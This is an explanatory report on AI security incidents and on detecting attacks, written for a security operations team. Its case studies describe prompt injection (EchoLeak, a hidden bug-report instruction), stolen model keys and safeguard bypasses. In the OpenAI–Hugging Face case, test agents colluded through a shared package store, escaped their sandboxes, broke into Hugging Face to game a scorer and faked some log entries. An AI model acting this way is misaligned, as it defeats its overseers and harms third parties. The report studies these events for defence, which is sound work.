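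The breach figure from the first edition, in 2024, is also unclear. BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* takes its figure from a survey of 150 IT security and data science leaders. A year later, HiddenLayer gave the 2024 figure as 67%. The higher figure may have included people who only thought a breach was probable, but HiddenLayer's release doesn't explain the difference. Known breaches either rose by seven points between the first two editions or fell by three, depending on which figure is right.

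In the 2026 edition, 53% of respondents said they had withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash, and in the 2025 edition 45% said they had done so over concerns about their reputation. If the 53% refers to all 250 respondents, at least 53% had experienced a breach at some point, though not necessarily in the past year. Some respondents may also have concealed breaches from the survey.

### IBM's narrower sample

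IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report is better designed for some purposes. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, does the fieldwork, and IBM sponsors the research and analyses the results. For the 2026 edition, the researchers held 3,558 interviews at 602 organisations, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). That is about six per organisation, so the results depend less on one executive's memory.

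In the 2025 edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 13% of 600 organisations reported a breach of AI models or applications and 8% didn't know whether they had had one (IBM (2025)). If the yes and no answers were correct, the true figure was between 13% and 21%. In 2026 the reported share was 21%, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Better awareness of breaches could explain the whole rise, though attacks may well have increased too.

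*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how they perceived threats, which gives some reason to take awareness seriously.

IBM's sample included only organisations that had suffered a data breach, so the 21% is not the share of all organisations with an AI breach. If one organisation in ten had a data breach during the year, 21% of those would be about 2% of all organisations. IBM's choice of sample could also help explain why far fewer respondents were unsure in its 2025 survey than in HiddenLayer's 2026 one, because an organisation that has just investigated a breach has had a reason to examine its logs.

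### What counts as an AI breach

The definition of an AI incident can change the reported rate as much as the sample does. Baker Donelson describes IBM's category as incidents in which attackers compromised AI systems, training data or infrastructure. IBM (2026) reports that the most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud settings that left AI workloads exposed (27%). The category can therefore include both a prompt injection and an unprotected storage folder next to a model. Both deserve the SOC's attention, but a cloud engineer could secure the folder without knowing anything about models.

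In HiddenLayer's 2025 survey, 45% of respondents traced breaches to malware in models from public repositories, but HiddenLayer's releases do not define "breach". Some respondents may have counted every warning from a model scanner, including false alarms about harmless files. A stricter definition would include only files whose code had run on the company's machines.

Some surveys also mix attacks on AI with attacks that use AI. SANS asked respondents which "AI-enabled attack techniques" they had observed or experienced, and 42% reported adversarial attacks on AI models, 45% deepfakes and 44% AI-generated phishing. Techzine's *70 percent of organizations see AI as the biggest data risk* reports a survey by the security company Thales in which nearly 60% of companies had faced deepfake attacks. That figure does not belong in a breach rate for models, because a deepfake of the bank's chief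 executive could fool an employee even if the bank had no AI systems.

### Sponsors and their headlines

A sponsor can influence a survey by choosing the questions and the headline, without inventing any figures. HiddenLayer sells a model scanner, and both the 2025 and 2026 editions of its survey name malware in public models or code as the most common source of AI breaches. Emerging Europe points out that IBM sells the identity and encryption products that its findings favour. ISC2 and SANS sell certificates or courses, so a skills shortage is good for their business. These findings may all be true, but a buyer should look for support from a source with less to gain.

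Headlines can also make an ordinary answer sound alarming. Netskope (2026), which sells tools for controlling employees' use of AI, reports that 94% of respondents have gaps in their view of AI activity and that only 6% claim to see their organisation's full AI pipeline. The two figures seem to be the same result reported twice. A careful security manager would rarely claim to see everything, so the 94% includes organisations with a single untracked chatbot as well as those with no monitoring.

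Basic details of a survey can differ between a company's own pages. HiddenLayer's press release gives a sample of 250, but *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the page that offers the full report, advertises research from more than 500 security professionals. The larger number may include people who contributed in other ways. For a random sample, doubling the number of respondents would cut the margin of error on the 73% from about 5.5 points to 4. That difference matters much less than how HiddenLayer found its respondents and what it asked them.

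## Reports of incidents and penetration tests

Incident reports describe the AI breaches that surveys only count, though usually from the point of view of the company that wrote them. A SOC preparing for a similar attack would want to know what the attacker reached, which team ran that system, what the logs recorded, who noticed the attack, how long that took, and what responders needed from data scientists. The following six cases answer some of these questions well, but they seldom identify the team that ran the system.

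### Stolen keys and unexpected bills

In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig described attackers who broke into a server running an out-of-date web framework, found cloud credentials and used them to run commercial language models at the victim's expense. Sysdig named the practice "LLMjacking" and thought the attackers were selling access to others. It estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day, and in September 2024 raised the figure to over $100,000 for the most expensive models.

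The cloud provider's audit log recorded the model requests, but under a valid account. Two patterns looked odd. The attackers learned which models the account could use by sending requests that the service rejected, and they checked whether the account was storing the text of its prompts. Sysdig's researchers noticed the attack but didn't name the victim, so the public record doesn't show which team ran the server or when that team would have found out. A list of the models the team used and the machines that called them would have been the most useful thing a data scientist could give the responders, since any other call would then be suspicious.

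Microsoft described the same crime from the provider's side in its case against a group it calls Storm-2139. It sued in December 2024 and in February 2025 named four of the people involved. According to Microsoft, the group collected customers' exposed keys for Microsoft's hosted AI services, bypassed the services' safety controls and sold access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft noticed the misuse because it could see traffic from many customers. It is unclear how each key leaked or which of the customer's teams had held it.

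If the bank's key had been among them, the forbidden requests would have appeared under the bank's name, and the data science team would have needed the application's own logs to show that the assistant never sent them.

In early 2026, Sysdig described an intruder who found keys in public cloud storage alongside an AI application's retrieval data, gained administrator rights in less than ten minutes and then ran several models. A data science team may think of such storage as a place for documents and not check it for keys or passwords.

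### Open servers and notebooks

Ray is a free tool that spreads AI work over many computers. Its maker, Anyscale, expected customers to keep it on a private network and didn't require a login, so anybody who can reach its control interface can run programs on those computers. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using internet-exposed Ray servers for about seven months. It called the campaign ShadowRay.

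The attackers mostly installed cryptocurrency miners, but the servers also held database passwords, keys for OpenAI and Hugging Face, and models still in training. Anyscale disputed that the missing login was a vulnerability, so some scanners didn't report it, and a SOC that relied on them would have seen a clean result.

Oligo noticed the campaign from outside and didn't name the victims. Seven months is a long time for a miner to go undetected, but heavy processor use is normal on a server that trains models. Only the people who submitted the training jobs could easily say which programs belonged there. In a second campaign, which Oligo reported in November 2025, the attackers limited their miners to about 60% of processor capacity, which made them even harder to tell from real work. By then, Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet.

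Attackers can get in through notebooks in a similar way. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-39987 update* relays a Sysdig report that attackers exploited marimo, a Python notebook, to install a botnet program they had placed on Hugging Face. The update advises defenders to restrict access to notebooks and look for unfamiliar programs and new start-up tasks, on Macs as well as servers. The advice about Macs suggests that data scientists' laptops may be at risk too.

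### Malicious files in model repositories

Some attackers wait for a data scientist to download a malicious model. Hawkins and Thompson's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* mentions an attack in which more than 100 models on Hugging Face contained a reverse shell, code that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and accepts commands. JFrog, a software company, reported about 100 malicious models in February 2024 and thought that researchers might have uploaded some of them, so the number is a poor measure of crime. It also doesn't show how many people loaded one of the models.

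In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter project delivered an infostealer, which collects passwords and keys from a computer. The copy looked convincing, and once people began downloading it, the site's trending list brought it more downloads. Researchers at HiddenLayer reported it on 7 May, about two days after downloads rose sharply.

Two days is fast, but an infostealer can steal credentials in seconds. A SOC that read the warning on 7 May would have needed to find out who in the company had downloaded the repository, and there may have been no record beyond a data scientist's memory. It would also have had to replace every key on the affected machine, including any for model providers, training data and cloud accounts. Public reports don't show how many organisations did this.

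### A hidden instruction in an email

Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated a weakness they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send confidential information to the attacker through a link that the application opened automatically, without the employee clicking anything.

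This was a demonstration, and Microsoft said it knew of no attacks that had harmed customers. Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May.

The attack closely resembles the one through the bank's insurance leaflet, except that Microsoft, the provider, ran the whole application. A customer's SOC might have seen an ordinary email arrive and an ordinary question to Copilot. To connect the two, it would have needed the retrieved text and the outgoing request, and the public accounts don't make clear which of these a customer could see in 2025. The customer's data scientists could have done little, since they hadn't built the assistant and couldn't change it.

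### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The best-documented case began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software vulnerability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses for customers so the results would show what the models could do.

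The sandboxes shared an internal package store, run on JFrog's Artifactory, from which agents could install software. The agents used it to leave messages for each other, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems by combining login tokens that users had exposed publicly with weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets.

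Two members of the evaluation group METR and a scientist from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Judging by the models' reasoning text, the main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and then fool it. The report did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans for repair, so the evidence on monitoring comes mainly from the two companies involved.

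### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI did have security monitoring on the research environment. Its technical report describes three alerts:

| Date | What the monitoring showed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of network ports inside the research environment | Traced the scan to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | A failure of the package store | Found that agents had administrator access, took the store offline and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
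| 19 July | Unusual identity-related activity connected with the package store | Stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

Any SOC might watch for port scans, outages and odd account activity, and an analyst could see that something was wrong without knowing about language models. It was harder to work out what the activity meant. On 27 June the responders correctly traced it to a test of hacking ability, and they also saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. Having a correct explanation seems to have made the alert look less dangerous to them. The bank's SOC could make the same mistake with the data science team's weekly attack tests.

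The knowledge also didn't reach the people who needed it. In late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The responders saw the board again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of detection and response weren't aware of the board or the significance of the agents' communication. It doesn't name the team that saw the agent in May or say whether that team told anybody in security.

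Agents regained internet access within a day of the restart on 7 July. Rebuilding the store had closed the routes that responders knew about, but the agents found another vulnerability. Responders had correctly treated the 5 July alert as a server compromise and repaired the server, but the research model that had learned to misuse it was still running.

The third alert led OpenAI to Hugging Face partly by luck. It came from agents attacking OpenAI's own computers, which OpenAI says was separate from the events that led to the break-in. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights a detail from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference: when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, Hugging Face had already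 done so. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might have traced the break-in to OpenAI without OpenAI's call.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the episode as a failure to act on warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds gaps in both governance and monitoring. The dates support both readings, because OpenAI had the first security alert two weeks before the break-in and people looked at it.

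OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, which uses software to check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. Before the incident, this mostly covered coding assistants that its staff used, with much less attention to research runs. OpenAI calculates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but on 27 June an earlier warning changed nothing. Probably more important, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule will work only if everyone agrees that an alert isn't false just because a test caused it.

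### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's dataset-processing pipeline opens files that strangers upload, so a user can attack it by uploading a malicious one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run the attacking agents' code. In under 13 hours, the agents went from there to administrator-level control across several groups of servers. An old configuration mistake helped them a great deal because it gave one shared credential far more power than it needed. The disclosure doesn't say which team ran the pipeline.

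The company's first account credits a language model that sorts security alerts with exposing the intrusion by linking several signals. Hugging Face's more detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to noze's summary of it, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the SIEM and other tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts didn't get the priority they deserved and nobody connected them in time. Both accounts can be true if the model linked the signals late.

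The agents spent about two and a half days inside, according to the timeline quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. noze counts four and a half days because it starts from 9 July, when the agents were still preparing elsewhere. Hugging Face's security team cut off network access on Monday 13 July, and most of the intrusion took place over the weekend. All three of OpenAI's alerts also fell on a Saturday or Sunday. Neither company blames weekend staffing, and the dates could be a coincidence. But Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

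The investigators then had more than 17,000 recorded events to read. They first tried commercial language models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own servers, which also avoided sending stolen credentials to other companies. The agents had disguised much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic.

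Hugging Face has many people who can set up a large model at short notice. A bank's SOC would probably have to ask its data science team to do it, and an incident is a bad time to ask for the first time.

### What only the researchers could supply

OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, as they would have with a human intruder. But they also had to stop a model that had copies running in different experiments. OpenAI had shut down most of that model family by 23 July, and it found and stopped one more copy on 29 July. Only the research side could say which versions descended from which and where they were running.

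Researchers could also explain why agents were behaving like this. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A SOC analyst would have seen only many similar sandboxes, but someone who knew the benchmark might have predicted that the trouble would start with the unsolved tasks.

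Reading the logs required expertise. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had successfully faked some entries to show a different command from the one they had run. The fakes were small. OpenAI, by contrast, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders see. The two teams may have examined different records, or may disagree about what counts as affecting a log. In either case, an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent can't write to, such as network logs from outside the sandbox.

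How far the models themselves caused the incident is disputed. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls it an operational failure because OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a shared service with network access. Engineers have known about this kind of mistake for decades. But the agents also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and hundreds of agents shared what they learned. A better sandbox might well have contained them, but a SOC that planned for a single intruder working at human speed would still have had very little time to respond.

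### Tests on MLOps platforms and agents

Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Their reports show what could happen and say nothing about how often it does.

Hawkins and Thompson, of IBM's professional attack team X-Force Red, tested three platforms on which companies build and store models: Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI. Their scenarios start with a stolen credential. In one, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login. In another, the attacker finds a BigML key in public code. In the third, the attacker moves from one employee's computer to a machine learning engineer's. The testers could then download models or private training data, and they showed how an attacker could poison the data.

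In the logs, an attacker listing and downloading models and datasets looks like a data scientist at work, because data scientists routinely do both. Hawkins and Thompson found few public detection rules for misuse of these platforms, so a SOC would probably have to write its own. To do so, it needs to know who normally exports models, how often, and to which machines. X-Force Red also released a tool that lets defenders imitate the attacks and see which log records appear. The study doesn't report how often a working SOC would notice these attacks.

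In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on companies' own agent products. The first test targeted an assistant that investigates bug reports on GitHub. The testers hid instructions in a bug report that the assistant received but a human reader couldn't see. When a developer asked the assistant to look at the report, it ran the testers' commands. From there, the testers reached storage that held copies of other customers' code.

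The second product was a platform where users build their own agents. Its model recognised some of the testers' code as unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging feature let the testers bypass the model and run code directly. They also found data left over from other sessions, which could have exposed one user's work to another.

The development teams had relied on their existing monitoring for ordinary cloud applications. It didn't flag the attacks, because the activity came from trusted internal services and the rules looked for outside addresses. Some of the agents' steps also weren't logged. The testers attacked a separate copy of the GitHub assistant, so a SOC watching the live service might have caught more.

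The GitHub assistant's team told the testers that a user who tags a bug report for the assistant consents to everything it then does. This view is worrying because a user can't consent to an instruction that the page doesn't show. Eykholt and colleagues recommend giving developers ready-made secure sandboxes, since few developers are experts in prompt injection.

### How many cases turned on the model

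The table compares the six cases by who noticed, how long it took and how the attacker got in.

| Case | Who noticed | Time taken | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cloud credentials, 2024 | Sysdig | Not stated | Out-of-date web software |
| Storm-2139 | Microsoft, as provider | Unclear | Customers' exposed keys |
| ShadowRay, first campaign | Oligo | About seven months | Control interface with no login |
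| Imitation OpenAI repository, 2026 | HiddenLayer | About two days after downloads rose | A convincing copy of a real project |
| EchoLeak | Aim Security, in a demonstration | No known attack; fixed about four months after the report | Hidden instructions that the model followed |
| Hugging Face break-in | Each company's own monitoring | At most two and a half days at Hugging Face; nine at OpenAI | Exposed tokens, software flaws and excessive permissions |

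In five of the six cases, the attacker got in through an ordinary weakness that a SOC already knows how to look for. Only EchoLeak depended on a model following an attacker's text, and an ordinary change, such as stopping the application from opening links automatically, would have made that theft harder. The penetration tests showed a broadly similar pattern. All the X-Force scenarios begin with a stolen credential, although the testers chose that starting point. One of the two agent products could be attacked without the model, while attacking the other required a prompt injection.

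In four of the cases, a generative model was the thieves' target, was manipulated by the attackers or carried out the intrusion. Only ShadowRay and the imitation repository could have happened in much the same way to a company that used no generative AI. A SOC can therefore prevent many of these attacks with its existing skills, but it will often need someone who understands the model to investigate them.

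The six cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how common each kind of attack is. Victims can notice stolen keys from the bill and a cryptocurrency miner from its use of electricity and processors, but a prompt injection may leave only a strange answer that nobody logs. Suppose there were 100 attacks through ordinary weaknesses and 100 attacks on models, and that 20 of the ordinary attacks but only four of the attacks on models became public. The published cases would show the same five-to-one ratio as the table, even though the two kinds were equally common.

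Incident reports also reflect the biases of whoever publishes them. Sysdig monitors cloud accounts and Oligo monitors running software, so they find attacks that appear there. Victims often have reasons to keep quiet, and those that do publish may leave out embarrassing details. Researchers get more attention for a new trick against a famous assistant than for another leaked password, so their demonstrations make attacks on models look more common than they are in crime.

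An incident can easily go uncounted. On 26 May 2026, seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, OpenAI's agents used six exposed tokens to get into Hugging Face accounts and set up a relay to the internet there. OpenAI found no connection between the two events. It described the May activity publicly only after the July break-in had led it to search its old logs.

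## Experiments on detecting and reconstructing attacks

A SOC can look for attacks on the bank's assistant by searching prompts for suspicious words, running a trained classifier over the text, or watching what the application does, such as which tools it calls and how much it spends. Researchers have tested keyword rules and classifiers fairly often, but published tests of behavioural rules are hard to find.

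### Keyword rules

Security teams often attack their own systems with simulation software, then write a detection rule for each attack that succeeds. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) automated the first draft of these rules. Maiorano's system sent 17 test attacks to a deliberately vulnerable chatbot, and usually about eight succeeded. For each success, the system looked up the attack's category in OWASP's list and filled in one of 23 rule templates. Each rule used the shared Sigma format and included a reference to the simulated attack, so an analyst could trace an alert back to it.

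The first version of the rules for detecting prompt injection listed phrases typical of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model drop its safety restrictions. The second added words such as "phishing" and "malware", and patterns that pair a verb such as "write" with something harmful. Maiorano tested both versions on 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests that was not used to write the rules.

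| Rules and test | AdvBench prompts caught (of 50) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First version, test script | 0 | 0 of 700 checks |
| Second version, test script | 31 | 4 of 26 harmless prompts |
| Second version, OpenSearch | 15 | 2 of 26 harmless prompts |

OpenSearch, a search engine that can serve as a SIEM, caught about half as many prompts as the test script, partly because its matching was case-sensitive. It also rejected the word-boundary code that many of the rules used, so Maiorano had to remove it. Eight rules for ordinary web attacks then matched nothing, which made their false positive rate of zero meaningless. A SOC that tested its rules only in a script could miss a failure like this.

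The stated false positive rate of 7.7% comes from two prompts out of 26. Even if the sample were random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%. It wasn't, because Maiorano chose prompts that were easy to confuse with attacks, such as a request to explain phishing for staff training. Bank customers do ask about phishing, though, so the rules could still raise many false alarms at a bank.

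A bigger problem is that AdvBench contains harmful requests, not prompt injections. The hidden sentence in the bank's insurance leaflet asked for an account look-up and a link, and it needn't have contained any of the words the rules search for. The 30% catch rate in OpenSearch therefore doesn't show how many injections the rules would catch. On HarmBench, a second collection with a wider range of harmful requests, the rules caught seven of 50.

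Keyword rules are still useful when the SOC knows exactly what to look for. After the leaflet attack, a search for the attacker's web address would quickly find other affected answers with almost no false alarms.

### Trained prompt classifiers

A prompt classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to score text as harmless or as an attack. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested several on the kind of text an assistant retrieves. A public classifier from ProtectAI did much better than keyword patterns, with a recall of 88.8% and a false positive rate of 7.0%. Meta's Prompt Guard had a similar recall, 90.0%, but flagged 69.0% of the harmless texts. Many of these were documentation and how-to guides, which are full of instructions and so are hard to distinguish from attacks without the user's question.

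False positive rates also vary with the form of the text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 classifiers on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two sets of simulated agent tasks that include the correct tool calls. Liu ran those calls without a model to produce outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the calls again, and counted an output as an attack only if it had changed.

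The table shows six of the classifiers, with their false positive rates at their normal settings. To compare recall fairly, Liu adjusted each classifier until it flagged 1% of harmless texts. BIPIA is an older set of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code.

| Classifier | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
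| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A team that chose PIGuard for its excellent BIPIA score would catch almost no attacks on AgentDojo. The BIPIA test resembled PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. That data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the instructions it had been trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on an instruction didn't help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text looked different. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent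 tests, had been trained on attacks inside documents and tool responses.

In one simulated banking task, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible attack score. Because a task usually involves several tool outputs, stopping the application whenever PIGuard raised an alert would make about 60% of the AgentDojo tasks fail without any attack. In a related test, removing the field labels from AgentDojo's structured data cut PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of recall. This change is easy to make, but it didn't make PIGuard a good detector for these outputs.

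Liu tested fixed attacks in simulated environments. An attacker who can keep rewording an injection until the classifier misses it would evade detection more often, so Liu treats the recall figures as upper limits. Almost all the classifiers were also poor at catching injections that ask for an unrelated but harmless task.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) focuses on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. One classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.98 out of 1, but it flagged about a third of 872 harmless security-related prompts from public sources. Shire and Kim trained three kinds of classifier themselves and tried every threshold, the score at which an alert fires. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on those prompts.

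Across five training runs of the same classifier that differed only in their random starting point, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A SOC therefore shouldn't copy a threshold from somebody else's classifier or keep its old one after retraining. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms.

### Large models as detectors

A SOC could instead ask a general language model whether a text contains an attack. Liu tried this with two fairly small models, giving them the user's request as well. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the two agent tests, fewer than the best classifiers did.

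*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested how well current frontier models detect attacks in web pages. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate, at 3.8% to 4.8%, with an F1 of 84% to 87%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 on all three text versions of the pages. Converting the pages to Markdown lowered recall by 14 to 16 points, even though the whole attack remained in the text. As with Liu's field labels, how an application prepares text affects what a detector finds.

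The study also found that in about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognised the injection when asked about it separately. A second call to the model, used only to check for injections, might therefore catch many attacks that succeed on the first call. It would also add cost to every request and raise some false alarms.

### Behavioural rules

The bank's rule about account look-ups after "general information" questions is a behavioural rule. Other behavioural rules could count tokens, the units of text that model providers bill for. An alert could fire when a conversation uses ten times as many tokens as usual, or when an account's daily cost doubles. A stolen key or an agent stuck in a loop might trigger either alert even if the conversation contains no suspicious words.

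These rules have an advantage over text detectors because an attacker can keep rewording an injection but still needs the look-up to get a customer's balances. They won't catch an attack that only changes the answer, such as the false fraud-line number. They also depend on a good definition of unusual behaviour, which the cloud monitoring in IBM's penetration tests lacked.

Maiorano's templates can't yet count events or require one event to follow another, and Maiorano lists detecting an injection followed by a tool call as future work. The template library includes a rule for unusually long prompts, but the tests on AdvBench and HarmBench covered only the prompt injection rules. So there is no good basis for saying that behavioural rules beat classifiers, although the claim is plausible.

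The bank could produce some evidence itself. It could run a proposed rule over last month's logs to see how often the rule fires in normal use, and send harmless test injections to see how many the rule catches.

### Why a 1% false positive rate is too high

Suppose customers send the assistant 200,000 prompts a day, of which 20 are attacks. A classifier with a recall of 95% catches 19 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 2,000 of the harmless prompts. Of the roughly 2,019 alerts, 19 are real, a precision of about 0.9%. At five minutes per alert, checking all the alerts would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 analysts working eight hours each.

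The general formula is:

precision = (recall × attack share) ÷ (recall × attack share + false positive rate × harmless share)

Here the attack share is 0.0001 and the harmless share is 0.9999. Raising recall to 100% would hardly change precision, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 20 false alerts and raise precision to 49%. The same arithmetic applies to other rare attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack. If only one in 1,000 is an attack, the false positive rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep precision about the same.

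Most published tests are too small to show a false positive rate of 0.01%. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) discusses a classifier with a reported rate of 0.5% on a test set of 465 records, which means at most two mistakes. According to the paper, the test data also came from the same source as the training data. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a text classifier flagged none of 1,000 real emails from the former energy company Enron, while three other defences flagged between 4.0% and 5.7%. This is an excellent result, but a classifier with a true rate of 0.3% could also produce it, and that rate would mean 600 false alerts a day at the bank.

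To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless examples without a single false alarm. The bank has enough traffic for this, and could run the classifier for a day and count its alerts without sending them to anyone. Only about one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, so the share of prompts flagged would be close to the false positive rate unless that rate was very low. Measuring recall is harder because the bank would need known attacks.

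Screening more text produces more false alerts. If the classifier also checks three retrieved passages for each question, it has four chances to raise one. With independent errors at 1% each, about 3.9% of harmless questions (1 − 0.99⁴) would raise at least one alert, or nearly 8,000 questions a day.

### Combining a prompt alert with an unusual tool call

Suppose a second rule flags unusual account look-ups. It fires in 80% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless conversations. The bank could alert an analyst when either rule fires or only when both do.

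| Rule | Attacks caught per day (of 20) | False alerts per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alert alone | 19 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Either alert | 19.8 | 2,990 | 0.7% |
| Both alerts, independent errors | 15.2 | 10 | 60% |
| Both alerts, related errors | 15.2 | 200 | 7% |

Before any alert, the odds that a conversation is an attack are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by its recall divided by its false positive rate. The prompt alert multiplies them by 95 (0.95 ÷ 0.01), and the unusual look-up alert multiplies them by 160 (0.80 ÷ 0.005). Together, the two alerts raise the odds to about 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 60%.

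The second alert should get its full weight only if its false alarms are independent of the first alert's. A customer might paste in a scam email and ask whether any money has left their account. The email sets off the classifier, and if the application mislabels the question as "general information", the legitimate look-up sets off the second rule. The last row of the table shows that if one in ten false prompt alerts overlaps in this way, the number of false alerts rises from 10 to 200. The bank should therefore measure the overlap in its own logs.

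Requiring both alerts also means missing about five attacks a day instead of one. The bank could keep the prompt alerts that don't reach an analyst as searchable records, in case a later complaint is about the same conversation.

Another option is to check only the conversations where an attack could do the most damage. *Evaluating Deception* recommends this because attacks make up a larger share of high-value decisions. If 20,000 of the bank's prompts lead to a look-up, including 18 of the 20 attacks, running the classifier on only those prompts would catch 17 attacks and produce about 200 false alerts, a precision of about 8%.

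A detector that takes little compute can also pass flagged text to a slower check instead of to a person. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) measures detectors by how many of these second checks they cause per million tool outputs. It assumes that 1% of outputs carry an attack and that the second check never misses one. Both assumptions are generous, and the 1% rate is a hundred times the attack share in the bank example.

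### Results from working SOCs

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) provides the best evidence from real SOC work. Customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from Microsoft's system and judged 80.1% correct. Microsoft's own experts reviewed another sample of 1,764 alerts and judged only 1.5% redundant or of little value. The system looks for general attacks on companies, such as an intruder running malicious programs, so these results don't show how well it would detect a prompt injection.

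The system also started from incidents under investigation and raised an alert in 15% of them. Attacks are far more common among such incidents than among 200,000 ordinary prompts, so high precision is much easier to reach. Precision was lowest (72.9%) for an attacker's first entry and highest (81.0%) for activity after a break-in, when more evidence can confirm the alert. The alerts that customers graded may not be typical, and precision doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed.

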